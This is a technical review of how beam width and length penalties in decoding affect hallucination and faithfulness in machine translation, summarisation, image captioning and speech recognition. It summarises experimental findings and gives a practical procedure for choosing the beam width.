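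In long sentences, a copy of the source can be much more probable than a good translation. Suppose the first copied token has a probability of 0.01 and the next nineteen have 0.99 each. The whole copy then has a probability of about 0.008, ten times that of a good translation with twenty tokens at 0.7 each (about 0.0008). Length normalisation doesn't help here either, because the two outputs are the same length.

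To test whether copies in the training data caused the damage from wide beams, Ott and colleagues took a clean set of German and English news commentary and replaced some of the translations with copies. With 1% copies, BLEU at a beam width of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, it fell by more than half at every width except 1. They then tried to improve a model trained on uncleaned data by filtering poor sentence pairs out of the training set and by rejecting any finished output that shared at least half of its words with the source. Each remedy greatly reduced the damage from wide beams, and together they raised BLEU 0.5 points above that of the original system.

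An untranslated copy is useless to the reader but adds no unsupported content, and *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) excludes copies from its definition of hallucination. Its experiments show that other kinds of bad training data do produce hallucinations. The researchers added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to 160,000 good ones and varied the pattern of the mismatch. In one version, they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 different, unrelated German sentences. The resulting model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". A model trained without the bad pairs translated it correctly.

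Another version paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones, and the model's output for the same sentence rambled and repeated itself. Raunak and colleagues studied training data, not search, so the experiment does not show how beam width affects such sentences. It does show that a model can learn from a limited number of bad examples to produce fluent text unrelated to the source. The quality of a deployed system's training data therefore affects how far a wide beam can be trusted.

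### When the most probable output is empty

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found with certainty the most probable output of an English-to-German translation model for each of 2,169 sentences. They first ran beam search to get one complete translation and its score. Then they searched the other possible texts one branch at a time, abandoning a branch as soon as its score fell below that of the best complete text so far. An abandoned branch cannot contain the most probable output, because adding tokens can only lower the score.

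For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation (the mode) was empty, with just the end-of-text token. Beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty output, but it failed to find the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and with a width of 100 it failed for 53.6%. Exact search, which always finds the mode, scored 2.1 BLEU, against 30.3 for a width of 10 and 29.3 for greedy search. So beam search works in practice partly because it often fails to find the most probable translation. In three other architectures, the mode was empty for 26% to 48% of sentences. Long sentences were affected most, and nearly all of those above 40 tokens had an empty mode.

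A model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a real one. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search on a Chinese headline about a bomb in a Thai tourist area. The model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −7.91, or about 0.0004. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60, or about 0.00007. The empty text is very improbable, but it needs only one unlikely token, while the real translation shares the remaining probability with every other wording of the headline.

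An empty output is faithful by the usual definition because it contains no unsupported statement, but it covers none of the source. It shows that the highest probability is a poor guide to quality. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring them to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable ones were still much too short. Dividing the score by the length restored normal lengths, but exact search with this correction reached 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search on the same sentences.

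### Is the mode the wrong target?

Eikema and Aziz argue that there was never a good reason to look for the mode, the most probable text. A translation model spreads its probability over so many texts that the mode may hold almost none of it, whereas in a task with a few possible answers, the most probable one may hold most of it.

They drew 1,000 random samples per sentence from models for English and German, Nepali and Sinhala. On sentences from the same sources as the training data, the distinct texts in those samples together held 16% to 58% of the total probability on average. On Nepali and Sinhala test sentences from another domain, they held less than 1%. The output of beam search appeared among the samples for only 5% to 8% of these sentences. The empty text appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair, but then only about once in 1,000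 samples.

The samples matched human translations in length and word choice better than the beam search outputs, which were usually too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the models are better than their most probable outputs suggest. They recommend using many samples to choose an output, as minimum Bayes risk decoding does. A single random sample is not enough, since on average it scored worse than beam search.

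Aboulalaâ explains why the mode, or most probable sequence, is rare by using repeated draws in which A has a probability of 0.8 and B of 0.2. The mode is A every time, but long sequences almost always contain about 80% A. The probability of drawing only A in 100 draws is about 2 in 10 billion. Information theorists call the sequences with the usual mixture the typical set. Aboulalaâ adds that text made up of the most probable token at every step is predictable and carries almost no information, which fits the loops and repetitions of beam search in open-ended writing.

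Yoshida and colleagues accept that modes are often bad but give a different reason, which would apply even to a perfect model. Suppose a source has N equally good outputs, and a small share e of the training examples contains one of 10 bad outputs instead. A model that reproduces the data exactly gives each good output a probability of (1 − e)/N and each bad one e/10. A bad output is the mode if

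e/10 > (1 − e)/N

The more ways there are to write a good answer, the less bad data it takes to make a bad output the most probable one. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, more than a third of the data must be bad. For an abstract of a scientific paper with 2^100 possible wordings, a share of about 8 in 10^30 is enough. Random samples would then practically never contain the bad output, but an exact search would return it every time.

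Yoshida and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences in Chinese-English translation and for 70.7% of prompts given to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. The LLaMA prompts with non-empty modes mostly asked for a single fact, so they had few valid answers. In two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, only 16% and 7.7% of modes were empty. Some of their other modes were also useless, and one version often just repeated part of the prompt. Yoshida and colleagues could not run exact search on the largest models of the time, so these figures do not show how common empty modes are in current systems.

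The explanation also implies that good texts rank just below the bad ones in probability, and this held for short outputs. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of exactly 8, 10 or 12 tokens, they nearly always found a fluent and relevant one. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that one should judge a model by its whole distribution, but therefore still considers the most probable text useful once the search avoids its specific failures.

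Searching for the mode also removes some errors. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, the training data consists of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Random samples contain 10 mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling is the most probable choice for every word. Search therefore protects against errors that vary from one text to the next, such as an occasional wrong name, but does badly with errors that always take the same form, such as an empty output or a stock sentence.

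### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

A search can also go wrong when the score's only fault is imprecision. The highest-scoring candidate often ranks first partly by chance, and comparing more candidates creates more chances for a bad one to score too high. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) calculated how many candidates a search can usefully compare.

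This beam search works on whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. A language model answers a question in steps of about a paragraph each, and the search keeps the k best partial answers after each step. The model then samples k continuations of each, so the search compares n = k² candidates at a time.

The calculation assumes that a candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for every candidate. One candidate is correct, and the other n − 1 are equally wrong. Their true quality is lower by a fixed gap. The noise on the correct candidate is a single draw and averages zero. The search, however, has to compare this candidate with the luckiest of the wrong ones, and the largest of n − 1 draws averages about

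noise × √(2 ln(n − 1))

where "noise" is the standard deviation. The correct candidate is ahead on average only while the gap is larger than this bonus. Squaring both sides of gap > noise × √(2 ln(n − 1)) and solving for n gives

n < 1 + exp(gap² / (2 × noise²))

The limit rises steeply with the quality of the scorer:

| Gap divided by noise | Largest useful pool | Largest beam width (k² candidates) |
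|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

These limits are cautious. Often several candidates are correct, and beam search keeps k of them, so a correct one doesn't have to rank first. The square-root formula also overstates the bonus in small pools. With 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bonus of 2.33 times the noise, while the more exact formula that Dalal and colleagues also derive gives about 1.77 times.

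They tested the idea on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths of 1 to 4. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token. Ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by average log-probability, so it closely resembles length-normalised beam search. The other was a separate model trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

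| Model | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Trained scorer, k = 1 | Trained scorer, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With the trained scorer, all three models did best at a width of 4. With perplexity, none of them improved noticeably and two got worse. The standard errors at a width of 4 are large (3.4 points for Llama), so the evidence that perplexity didn't noticeably help is stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

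Noise alone does not fully explain a loss of accuracy. Under the assumptions of the calculation, the correct candidate is still more likely to have the highest score than any one of the wrong ones, so choosing the highest score cannot do worse than choosing at random from the same pool. If accuracy really falls below that of a single sample, wrong steps must systematically get better perplexity scores, for example because they are more predictable. Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 questions that a single sample answered correctly and a beam of 4 got wrong, and found that the wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores.

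The results concern reasoning steps and correct answers, not tokens and faithfulness. Ordinary beam search compares all possible next tokens instead of a few independent samples, so the formula cannot give the right beam width for a translator or summariser. A wider search probably still helps only if the scorer can tell good candidates from bad ones. As quick checks, Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing widths 1 and 2 on a small sample and looking at the difference between the two highest scores. In one subject, this difference was below 0.1 in 44% of the perplexity-based choices, which makes those choices close to random.

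### Low probability as a warning sign

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, found that a model's own probabilities work very well for detecting hallucinations, even though probable text can be unsupported. Their model translated about 1.3 million German sentences, all similar to its training data, into English. Several detection methods then picked out suspicious translations, and professional translators labelled 3,415 of them and found 294 hallucinations. One hallucination translated a sentence about mobile phones that can do almost everything except housework as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

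The best detector that needed no reference translation was the average log-probability per token, with lower values indicating a more likely hallucination. It detected about as many hallucinations as COMET, a trained quality measure that uses a reference. COMET-QE, which works without one, missed almost all of the translations that were unrelated to the source. A low log-probability does not prove that a translation is hallucinated, since a third of a sample of 200 low-scoring translations were correct.

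This is compatible with the rest of the evidence because a detector and a search make different comparisons. The detector compares the final outputs for different inputs. The search compares different candidates for the same input. The earlier four-token example shows both, with a second, familiar sentence added:

| Input | Candidate | Token probabilities | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
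| Familiar | Supported, returned by the search | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Unfamiliar | Supported | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | Unsupported, returned by the search | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.65 |

The hallucinated output scores much lower than the correct output for the other input (−0.65 against −0.11), so a detector would flag it. But for the unfamiliar input, the hallucination scores slightly higher than the supported translation, so the search picks it. When the model handles an input badly, all the candidates for that input score lower, so the score can show that an input is difficult without showing which candidate is right.

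Guerreiro and colleagues also tested log-probability as a way of choosing between candidates. For each of the 200 suspicious translations, they generated ten new ones by running the model with random parts of the network switched off. They then kept the candidate that scored best on either COMET-QE or the original model's average log-probability. With COMET-QE, the share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of hallucinations fell to about a third. Choosing by log-probability gave fewer correct translations and more hallucinations than choosing by COMET-QE, even though log-probability was better at detecting hallucinations.

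However, the two differed little in how well they selected translations, and choosing by log-probability also replaced most of the bad translations with good ones. On text that resembles the training data, the more probable of a few candidates is usually also the better one, and Guerreiro and colleagues attribute most hallucinations there to bad luck in generation. This agrees with Wang and Sennrich's finding that, on familiar text, the correct translation is much more probable than the alternatives from the first few words. The serious failures described above come from unfamiliar text, from faulty training data that the search can reach, and from searches thorough enough to find the most probable output.

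Quality may also rise with probability only up to a point. Eikema and Aziz cite a study of open-ended generation by Zhang and colleagues, in which human ratings of texts of the same length rose with probability and then fell. Both a low probability and the highest possible one can therefore be signs of poor text.

The decoder already computes the average log-probability, so using it as an alarm takes no extra computation. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold on clean text similar to the training data. They flagged the lowest 0.4% of scores, and a sample of 10,000 sentences gave nearly the same threshold as the full set. When an input falls below the threshold, generating new candidates and choosing among them with a different score makes more sense than widening the beam, because a wider beam would rank candidates by the same probabilities that triggered the alarm.

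## Choosing the beam width

Experiments disagree about what a wider beam does to faithfulness. Wang and Sennrich found that a translation model produced text unrelated to its source more often as the beam widened. Wan and colleagues found that summaries of news articles became more faithful. The two studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Translation study | Summarisation study |
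|---|---|---|
| Task | German to English | One or a few sentences about an English news article |
| Models | Transformers trained on medical texts | BART-large and PEGASUS-large, fine-tuned on each dataset |
| Test inputs | IT, law, the Koran and subtitles | Articles of the same kind as the training data |
| Beam widths | 1, 4 and 50 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 |
| Judges | Two native German speakers with bilingual schooling | Four automatic measures at every width; three online workers per summary at widths 1 and 10 |
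| What counts as an error | An at least partly fluent translation with unrelated content | Any factual error, measured against the article |
| Outputs that people rated | 200 per model at widths 1 and 50, 500 at width 4 | 200 per dataset at each of the two widths |

### Translations of unfamiliar text

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, gave the first widely known report that neural translation gets worse at large beam widths. They ran the University of Edinburgh's 2016 systems on eight language pairs. In the older statistical systems, a wider search usually gave better translations, with diminishing returns. In the neural systems, quality rose to a peak and then fell in almost every case. The best width was 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each translation's score by its length moved the peak to between 30 and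 50 for almost all pairs, but quality still fell beyond it.

Koehn and Knowles measured BLEU, which declined with wide beams mainly because the translations were shorter. They saw invented content in a separate experiment, where they did not vary the beam width. A system trained on software texts translated "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Switches to paused", and one trained on the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls".

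Wang and Sennrich connected the two problems. They counted hallucinations at three beam widths for four versions of their medical model. Two versions used label smoothing, which gives every token in the vocabulary a small part of the target probability during training to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Two had a second stage of minimum risk training. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated translations on the unfamiliar texts.

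| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| Standard, then minimum risk training | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| With label smoothing | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| With label smoothing, then minimum risk training | 24 | 26 | 32 |

The rate rose at both steps in all four versions. The largest rise, from 27% to 39%, is about 2.6 times its standard error if the samples were independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point rise from width 1 to width 4 in the same version is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and is credible mainly because the rate also rose in the other three versions. The raters agreed moderately on whether a translation matched the source (kappa = 0.54).

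BLEU was highest at width 4 in all four versions, so an engineer who tuned the width on BLEU would have picked a setting that produced more hallucinations than greedy search.

On medical text, the rate was only 1% to 2%, but Wang and Sennrich report it for just one beam width. A small effect of width would be hard to detect at such low rates. If a width of 50 raised a 1% rate to 1.44%, the same proportional increase as in the third row of the table, a study would need about 10,000 translations at each width to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

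### What minimum risk training changes

Minimum risk training gives each translation that the model samples for a sentence a share of the probability and a loss:

share of y = P(y|x)^α / sum of P(y'|x)^α over all the samples y'

loss of y = 1 − BLEU of y against the reference

risk = sum over the samples of (share × loss)

The exponent α sets how strongly the shares favour the more probable samples. Wang and Sennrich drew four translations per sentence and left the reference out of the sample.

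Suppose the four samples have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and losses of 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The risk is 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.55. The sample with a loss of 0.9 shares almost no wording with the reference, as a hallucination would. If the model moves 0.2 of the share from that sample to the one with a loss of 0.3, the risk falls to 0.43. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the risk, so unrelated translations lose probability even if each token follows naturally from the one before.

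Minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate at every beam width, by 11% to 21% in relative terms. It changed the translation "Do not pass it" to "We have found it", which is nearly right. It changed the translation of the Koran verse from "Do not drive or use machines" to "Do not apply to dleugner". This is also a bad translation, but readers can tell from the half-copied German word that something is wrong.

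The evidence that minimum risk training makes wide beams safer is weaker. With label smoothing, widening the beam from 1 to 50 raised the rate by 44% before the training and by 33% after it. Without label smoothing, it raised the rate by 32% before and 38% after. The training lowered the rate overall, but the rate still rose as the beam widened.

For someone who cannot retrain the model, narrowing the beam reduces hallucinations about as much as retraining would. Greedy search with the label-smoothed model gave 27% hallucinations, and minimum risk training with a beam of 4 gave 26%. Greedy search slightly lowered the BLEU score.

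### Summaries of news articles

Wan and colleagues ran published versions of BART (406 million parameters) and PEGASUS (568 million) on the complete test sets of CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which contain more than 11,000 articles each. The table gives the DAE error rate in per cent at each beam width.

| Beam width | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS | XSum, BART | XSum, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
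| 1 | 8.15 | 15.44 | 65.35 | 68.33 |
| 2 | 5.80 | 11.40 | 64.62 | 67.72 |
| 4 | 4.11 | 9.50 | 63.81 | 67.16 |
| 6 | 3.76 | 8.72 | 63.71 | 66.86 |
| 8 | 3.39 | 8.66 | 63.52 | 66.73 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 8.23 | 63.49 | 66.48 |

On CNN/DailyMail, a beam of 10 cut BART's error rate by more than half and PEGASUS's by almost half. A beam of 4 gave more than four-fifths of that improvement. The other measures also improved. For example, 69.6% of BART's greedy summaries passed FactCC, compared with 84.2% of those from a beam of 10.

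On XSum, the DAE error rate fell by less than 2 points for each model, but the share of summaries that FactCC accepted also fell slightly, from 23.5% to 23.0% for BART and from 24.5% to 22.8% for PEGASUS. On WikiHow, a third dataset made up of how-to articles, beam search lowered the DAE error rate of PEGASUS from 75.3% to 60.2%, but the share that FactCC accepted fell from 89.6% to 87.2%.

The human ratings show the same split between the two news datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, raters found no error in 92.5% of the greedy summaries and 98.0% of those from a beam of 10. They found major errors in 4% of the greedy summaries and none of the beam summaries. The difference in error-free summaries, 11 out of 200, is probably real because it is at least 2.5 times its standard error. The two methods can have received different verdicts on at most 19 articles (15 faulty greedy summaries plus 4 faulty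 beam summaries), so the standard error is at most √19, or about 4.4 summaries. On XSum, the gap between greedy search (45.0% error-free) and beam search (43.5%) is too small to show which is better.

Wan and colleagues conclude that large beams give the most faithful summaries, and Ye and colleagues repeat this as a general rule when explaining how they produce their training pairs. The rule is well supported for CNN/DailyMail, but for one-sentence summaries like those in XSum, the evidence for it consists of small differences in automatic scores, and the human ratings do not confirm it.

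### The best candidate in the beam and the one that the search returns

Beam search with a width of 10 produces ten finished summaries and returns the one with the highest model score. For each automatic measure, Wan and colleagues also picked the summary that scored best on that measure. The table compares these two ways of choosing for BART.

| Measure | CNN/DailyMail, returned | CNN/DailyMail, best | XSum, returned | XSum, best |
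|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC (higher is better) | 84.2 | 90.8 | 23.0 | 41.9 |
| DAE error rate (lower is better) | 3.3 | 1.9 | 63.5 | 50.8 |
| QuestEval (higher is better) | 60.0 | 63.3 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| BS-Fact (higher is better) | 94.2 | 94.6 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

As the beam widened, the best score among the candidates kept rising, but the score of the returned summary rose only slightly. A wider beam therefore finds better candidates more often than the model's probabilities rank them first.

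This gap is overstated, because the highest of ten noisy scores is partly luck. On XSum, choosing the candidate with the highest FactCC score raised the FactCC score by 19 points but left the DAE error rate unchanged at 63.5%. If the chosen summaries had really become that much more faithful, the DAE error rate should have fallen at least somewhat.

The candidates in a beam are also very similar. *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows the six candidates that BART produced for a BBC article about a cancer research centre in Manchester. All six begin "The University of Manchester has been awarded" and differ only in the amount: £3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m or £4.5m. The article does not give an amount. A wider beam would probably have added candidates with other amounts.

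### When a wider beam helps on XSum

Cao and colleagues blame the training data. The journalist's own summary of the Manchester article mentions a £12.8m boost, so the model learns to name a sum whether or not the article contains one. Their remedy adds a "reject" option to the vocabulary, which the model can use in training when it cannot predict a name or number from the article. If p is the probability of the reference token and r the probability of rejecting, the loss for that token is

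loss = −(1 − r) × ln(p / (1 − r)) − α × ln(1 − r)

Here α is a weight that discourages the model from rejecting everything. Suppose the reference token is "12.8" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. Without the reject option, the loss is −ln(0.001) = 6.9, and training strongly pushes the model to invent such figures. With r = 0.9 and α = 1, the loss is 0.46 + 2.30 = 2.8. The model can thus reduce its loss by learning where it lacks information.

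The search then uses what the model has learned, and subtracts a penalty from each candidate's score:

score = log-probability − λ × average over the tokens of ln(1 / (1 − r))

The model never prints the reject token. Among 835 names, numbers and other details that people had checked, it rejected 78% of the false ones and 13% of those the article supported.

Cao and colleagues then compared this model with ordinary BART on XSum at widths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Ordinary BART's error rate fell only slightly as the beam widened, which agrees with the XSum results of Wan and colleagues and extends them to width 32. With greedy search, the new model's error rate was almost the same as BART's, but it fell quickly at larger widths.

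The penalty makes no difference at a beam width of 1 because r in the formula depends only on the text so far. It is the same for every possible next token, so it cannot change what greedy search picks. A wider beam holds several different texts, and the penalty can move one that the source supports ahead of one that it doesn't. The improvement therefore comes from combining a wider search with a score that contains information about the source. Dalal and colleagues found the same for reasoning steps, where a wider beam helped only with the trained scorer.

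The error rates in this comparison come from automatic measures. In a separate test at a beam width of 6, people compared the two models' summaries of 150 articles. They preferred the new model's summary for 39% of the articles and BART's for 23%, and the rest were ties.

### Image captions

For image captions, the effect of beam width depends on how the model was trained. Rohrbach and colleagues compared a width of 5 with narrower beams. Every captioner with standard training, which raises the probability of the next word in a human caption, mentioned the fewest objects missing from the image at a width of 5.

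They also tested captioners with self-critical training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards captions for a high CIDEr score. Some of these named absent objects more often with the wider beam. Att2In, for example, did so in 10.8% of its captions with greedy search and 12.2% with a beam width of 5.

Self-critical training closely resembles minimum risk training, since both let the model generate complete outputs and reward those that resemble a reference. Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations in translation, but self-critical training increased them in three of the five captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues trained with and without it, from 8.4% to 13.6% of captions in the worst case, at a beam width of 5. They suggest that CIDEr, the score used as the reward, does not penalise invented objects enough. If so, a model can learn to add likely objects to raise its reward, and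 a wider beam finds more of the captions that this training has made probable. Training on complete outputs therefore does not guarantee that a wide beam is safe, and the choice of width should also take into account which score the training rewarded.

Newer models write much longer descriptions. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that handles images and text, describe 500 photographs using greedy search with a limit of 512 tokens. The descriptions averaged 118 tokens, and 50.0% mentioned an object that was not in the photograph. Beam search may do even worse on such long texts. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, absent objects appeared more often with beam search than with greedy search at a limit of 512 tokens, but less often at a limit of 64. The captions in Rohrbach and colleagues' study were single short sentences, so a beam may help short captions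 and hurt long descriptions. No one has varied width and length together over enough steps to confirm this.

Beam width makes little difference on yes-or-no questions because there is little to search over. In *Attention to details, logits to truth* (2026), beam search scored 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than greedy search on *POPE*, a test that asks whether a given object is in the picture. The study also tuned a setting that strengthens the model's attention to the image. The useful range was 0.3 to 0.5 with greedy search and 0.1 to 0.2 with beam search, so other settings may need retuning when the beam width changes.

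### Comparisons on recent translation and speech models

Most recent comparisons of beam widths measure general quality instead of faithfulness. The largest, *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tests widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on translation from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model. It measures quality with chrF++, which counts short runs of characters that the translation shares with a reference. About half of the languages benefited from a width of 7, and the best width varied widely across languages.

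The study then looked for properties of the languages in 364 language pairs that could predict how much widening the beam from 1 to 7 would raise the output's probability and quality. Those properties explained about half of the variation in the probability gain, but only 9% of the variation in the quality gain. The more web text there was in the target language, a rough stand-in for training data, the more the wider beam improved quality and the less it raised probability.

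In languages that the model handles poorly, then, a wider search mostly finds text with a higher probability under the model, with less benefit to the reader. The probabilities of translations by Tower+, a 9-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation, also rose most in languages it was not trained to translate. Overlap with a reference does not measure whether any of these translations were hallucinations, but the pattern is what one would expect from the medical model.

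*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, on recordings with added silence or non-speech sounds, where it sometimes writes words that nobody spoke. A beam width of 1 produced the fewest of these hallucinations, and larger widths produced more. The Bengali system ShobdoSetu, by contrast, made fewer word errors with a width of 5 than with greedy search, mainly because greedy search skipped muffled passages. A wide beam may thus recover missed speech but also invent words, so a transcription test needs recordings with and without speech.

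According to *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient for general language models, and wider beams bring diminishing gains. Wang and colleagues advise beam search for tasks with a fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarisation. Both recommendations concern general quality, and neither is accompanied by a test of faithfulness.

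### Why the results differ

The translation and summarisation results already differ at width 4, so the range of widths tested is not the main reason for the difference. In the translation study, the hallucination rate had risen by width 4 in all four versions of the model. In the summarisation study, the DAE error rate had fallen by width 4 for both models on both datasets, and the summaries did not get worse at width 32. How a summariser behaves at a width of 50 or 100 remains unknown.

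Domain shift probably explains much of the difference. The translation model worked on texts unlike its training data, and the summarisers worked on familiar ones. The per-token probabilities of correct and unrelated translations fit this explanation, and so do the results for Whisper and for languages with little training data. A direct test would run the same model at several widths on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and count the unsupported outputs, but Wang and Sennrich varied the width only on unfamiliar texts, and Wan and colleagues used only familiar ones.

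The explanation that noisy training references make wide beams harmful has better experimental support. Ott and colleagues made wide beams harmful by adding copied sentences to clean translation data, although they measured the harm with BLEU rather than a faithfulness metric. Cao and colleagues show that a wide beam can improve summaries on XSum, whose references often contain unsupported details, once the model can recognise such details. They changed both the training and the search score, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

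Copying is a plausible but untested explanation for why the effect of a wider beam differs between tasks. A thorough search tends to find passages copied from the source. Such a copy is a failure in translation but usually a faithful sentence in a CNN/DailyMail summary. XSum summaries are single, newly worded sentences, which leaves less room for copying, and the wider beam helped little there. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare beam widths for summaries with the same share of copied words.

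The raters also counted different things. The translation raters counted only output with unrelated content, while the summary raters counted any error, including a wrong name in an otherwise good sentence. Search is good at removing errors that vary between candidates but bad at removing those that every candidate shares, such as the sum of money in Manchester. This would explain how BLEU and the number of hallucinations could both rise between widths 1 and 4, with most translations getting slightly better while a few more became useless.

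### A procedure for choosing k

The best beam width depends on the model and the inputs, so measuring it is safer than copying it from a paper. The following procedure needs no retraining.

1. Fix the length penalty, the length limits and the prompt. For Koehn and Knowles, a change in length normalisation alone moved the best width from between 4 and 30 to between 30 and 50, so a width chosen under one penalty may be wrong under another.
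2. Use a familiar and an unfamiliar set of inputs. Include some inputs with nothing to report, such as silent recordings or nearly empty documents, if the system may meet them.
3. Run widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on both sets. Larger widths are rarely worth testing, because most of the gain in summaries came by width 4.
4. Measure faithfulness, length and copying as for any other change of decoder, but have people rate pairs only from the two most promising widths.
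5. Weight the two error rates by how often each kind of input occurs in use, and take the width with the lowest total. If two widths are about equal, take the smaller. On one graphics processor, a summarisation run took Wan and colleagues about two hours with greedy search and four with beam search.

The weighting can change the answer. If u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, the overall error rate is

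(1 − u) × rate on familiar inputs + u × rate on unfamiliar inputs

The table uses invented error rates to show which width is best for which values of u.

| Beam width | Errors on familiar inputs | Errors on unfamiliar inputs | Best if u is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 25% | above 60% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 26% | 18% to 60% |
| 4 | 9.6% | 30% | 5% to 18% |
| 8 | 9.4% | 34% | below 5% |

A beam width of 4 would work well here for a system that mostly sees familiar inputs, although it is clearly worse for unfamiliar ones. The calculation weights all errors equally. If the errors on unfamiliar inputs are complete fabrications and those on familiar inputs are small slips, the fabrications should get more weight, which favours a narrower beam.

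A system can also use two widths, translating everything with a width of 4 and then retranslating with greedy search (a width of 1) any input whose output has an unusually low average log-probability, the warning signal that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. No study has tested this combination, so it needs the same measurements as a single width.

Before the beam is widened further, reading all the finished candidates for about 50 faulty outputs can show whether more width is likely to help. If every candidate contains the same unsupported statement, more width will probably not help, and the cause is more likely to be the training data. If some candidates are correct, the search found a good text but didn't select it, so a better way of choosing among the candidates will help more than adding new ones. The checks by Dalal and colleagues also apply here, especially the difference between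 the two highest scores.

### Signs that the beam is too wide

The easiest sign to detect that a beam is too wide is that outputs get shorter as the width grows, with empty outputs as the extreme case. A few very short outputs among many normal ones may barely change the average length, so the share of outputs below, say, half the usual length for their source is more informative.

In translation, another sign that the beam is too wide is output in the wrong language. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that, for German to French and Czech to German, wider beams produced a larger share of such translations and significantly lower quality. Many of these translations are probably near-copies of the source, since the French-to-German translations that came out in French had an average BLEU of 85.3 against their own source sentences. Language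 identification software can count these errors without a reference translation.

Stock sentences are harder to notice because each one reads well. A translation model trained on medicine leaflets may return a warning about driving for several unrelated inputs. Counting identical or nearly identical outputs for different sources will reveal this. If the count rises with the beam width, the wider beam is producing more memorised text.

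The decoder's probabilities give two more signs. One is an output whose first token was very improbable and whose later tokens were almost certain. The other is a total log-probability that keeps rising as the beam widens while the faithfulness score stays flat or falls. In the second case, the search is finding more probable text, but the extra probability is no longer related to the source.

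## Setting the length penalty and length limits

The beam width determines how many candidates a search can find, and the length settings largely determine which of them it returns. Raw scores favour short texts, so a translation system that uses them tends to omit content. Length corrections prevent this, but a strong one can also make a text score higher with an unsupported addition than without it.

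### The formulas

In these formulas, S is the log-probability of a finished text and n is its number of tokens, including the end-of-text token.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No correction | S |
| Division by length | S / n |
| Division by a power of length | S / n^α |
| Google form | S / ((5 + n) / 6)^α + coverage penalty |
| Word reward | S + γ × n |
| Bounded word reward | S + r × (n or the expected length, whichever is smaller) |

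Dividing by length gives the average log-probability per token. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, describe this as the most widely used correction because it has no setting to tune. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, started with it, then divided by the length raised to a power α, usually getting the best results with α between 0.6 and 0.7. They settled on the formula in the fourth row. With α = 0, both of these later divisions leave S unchanged.

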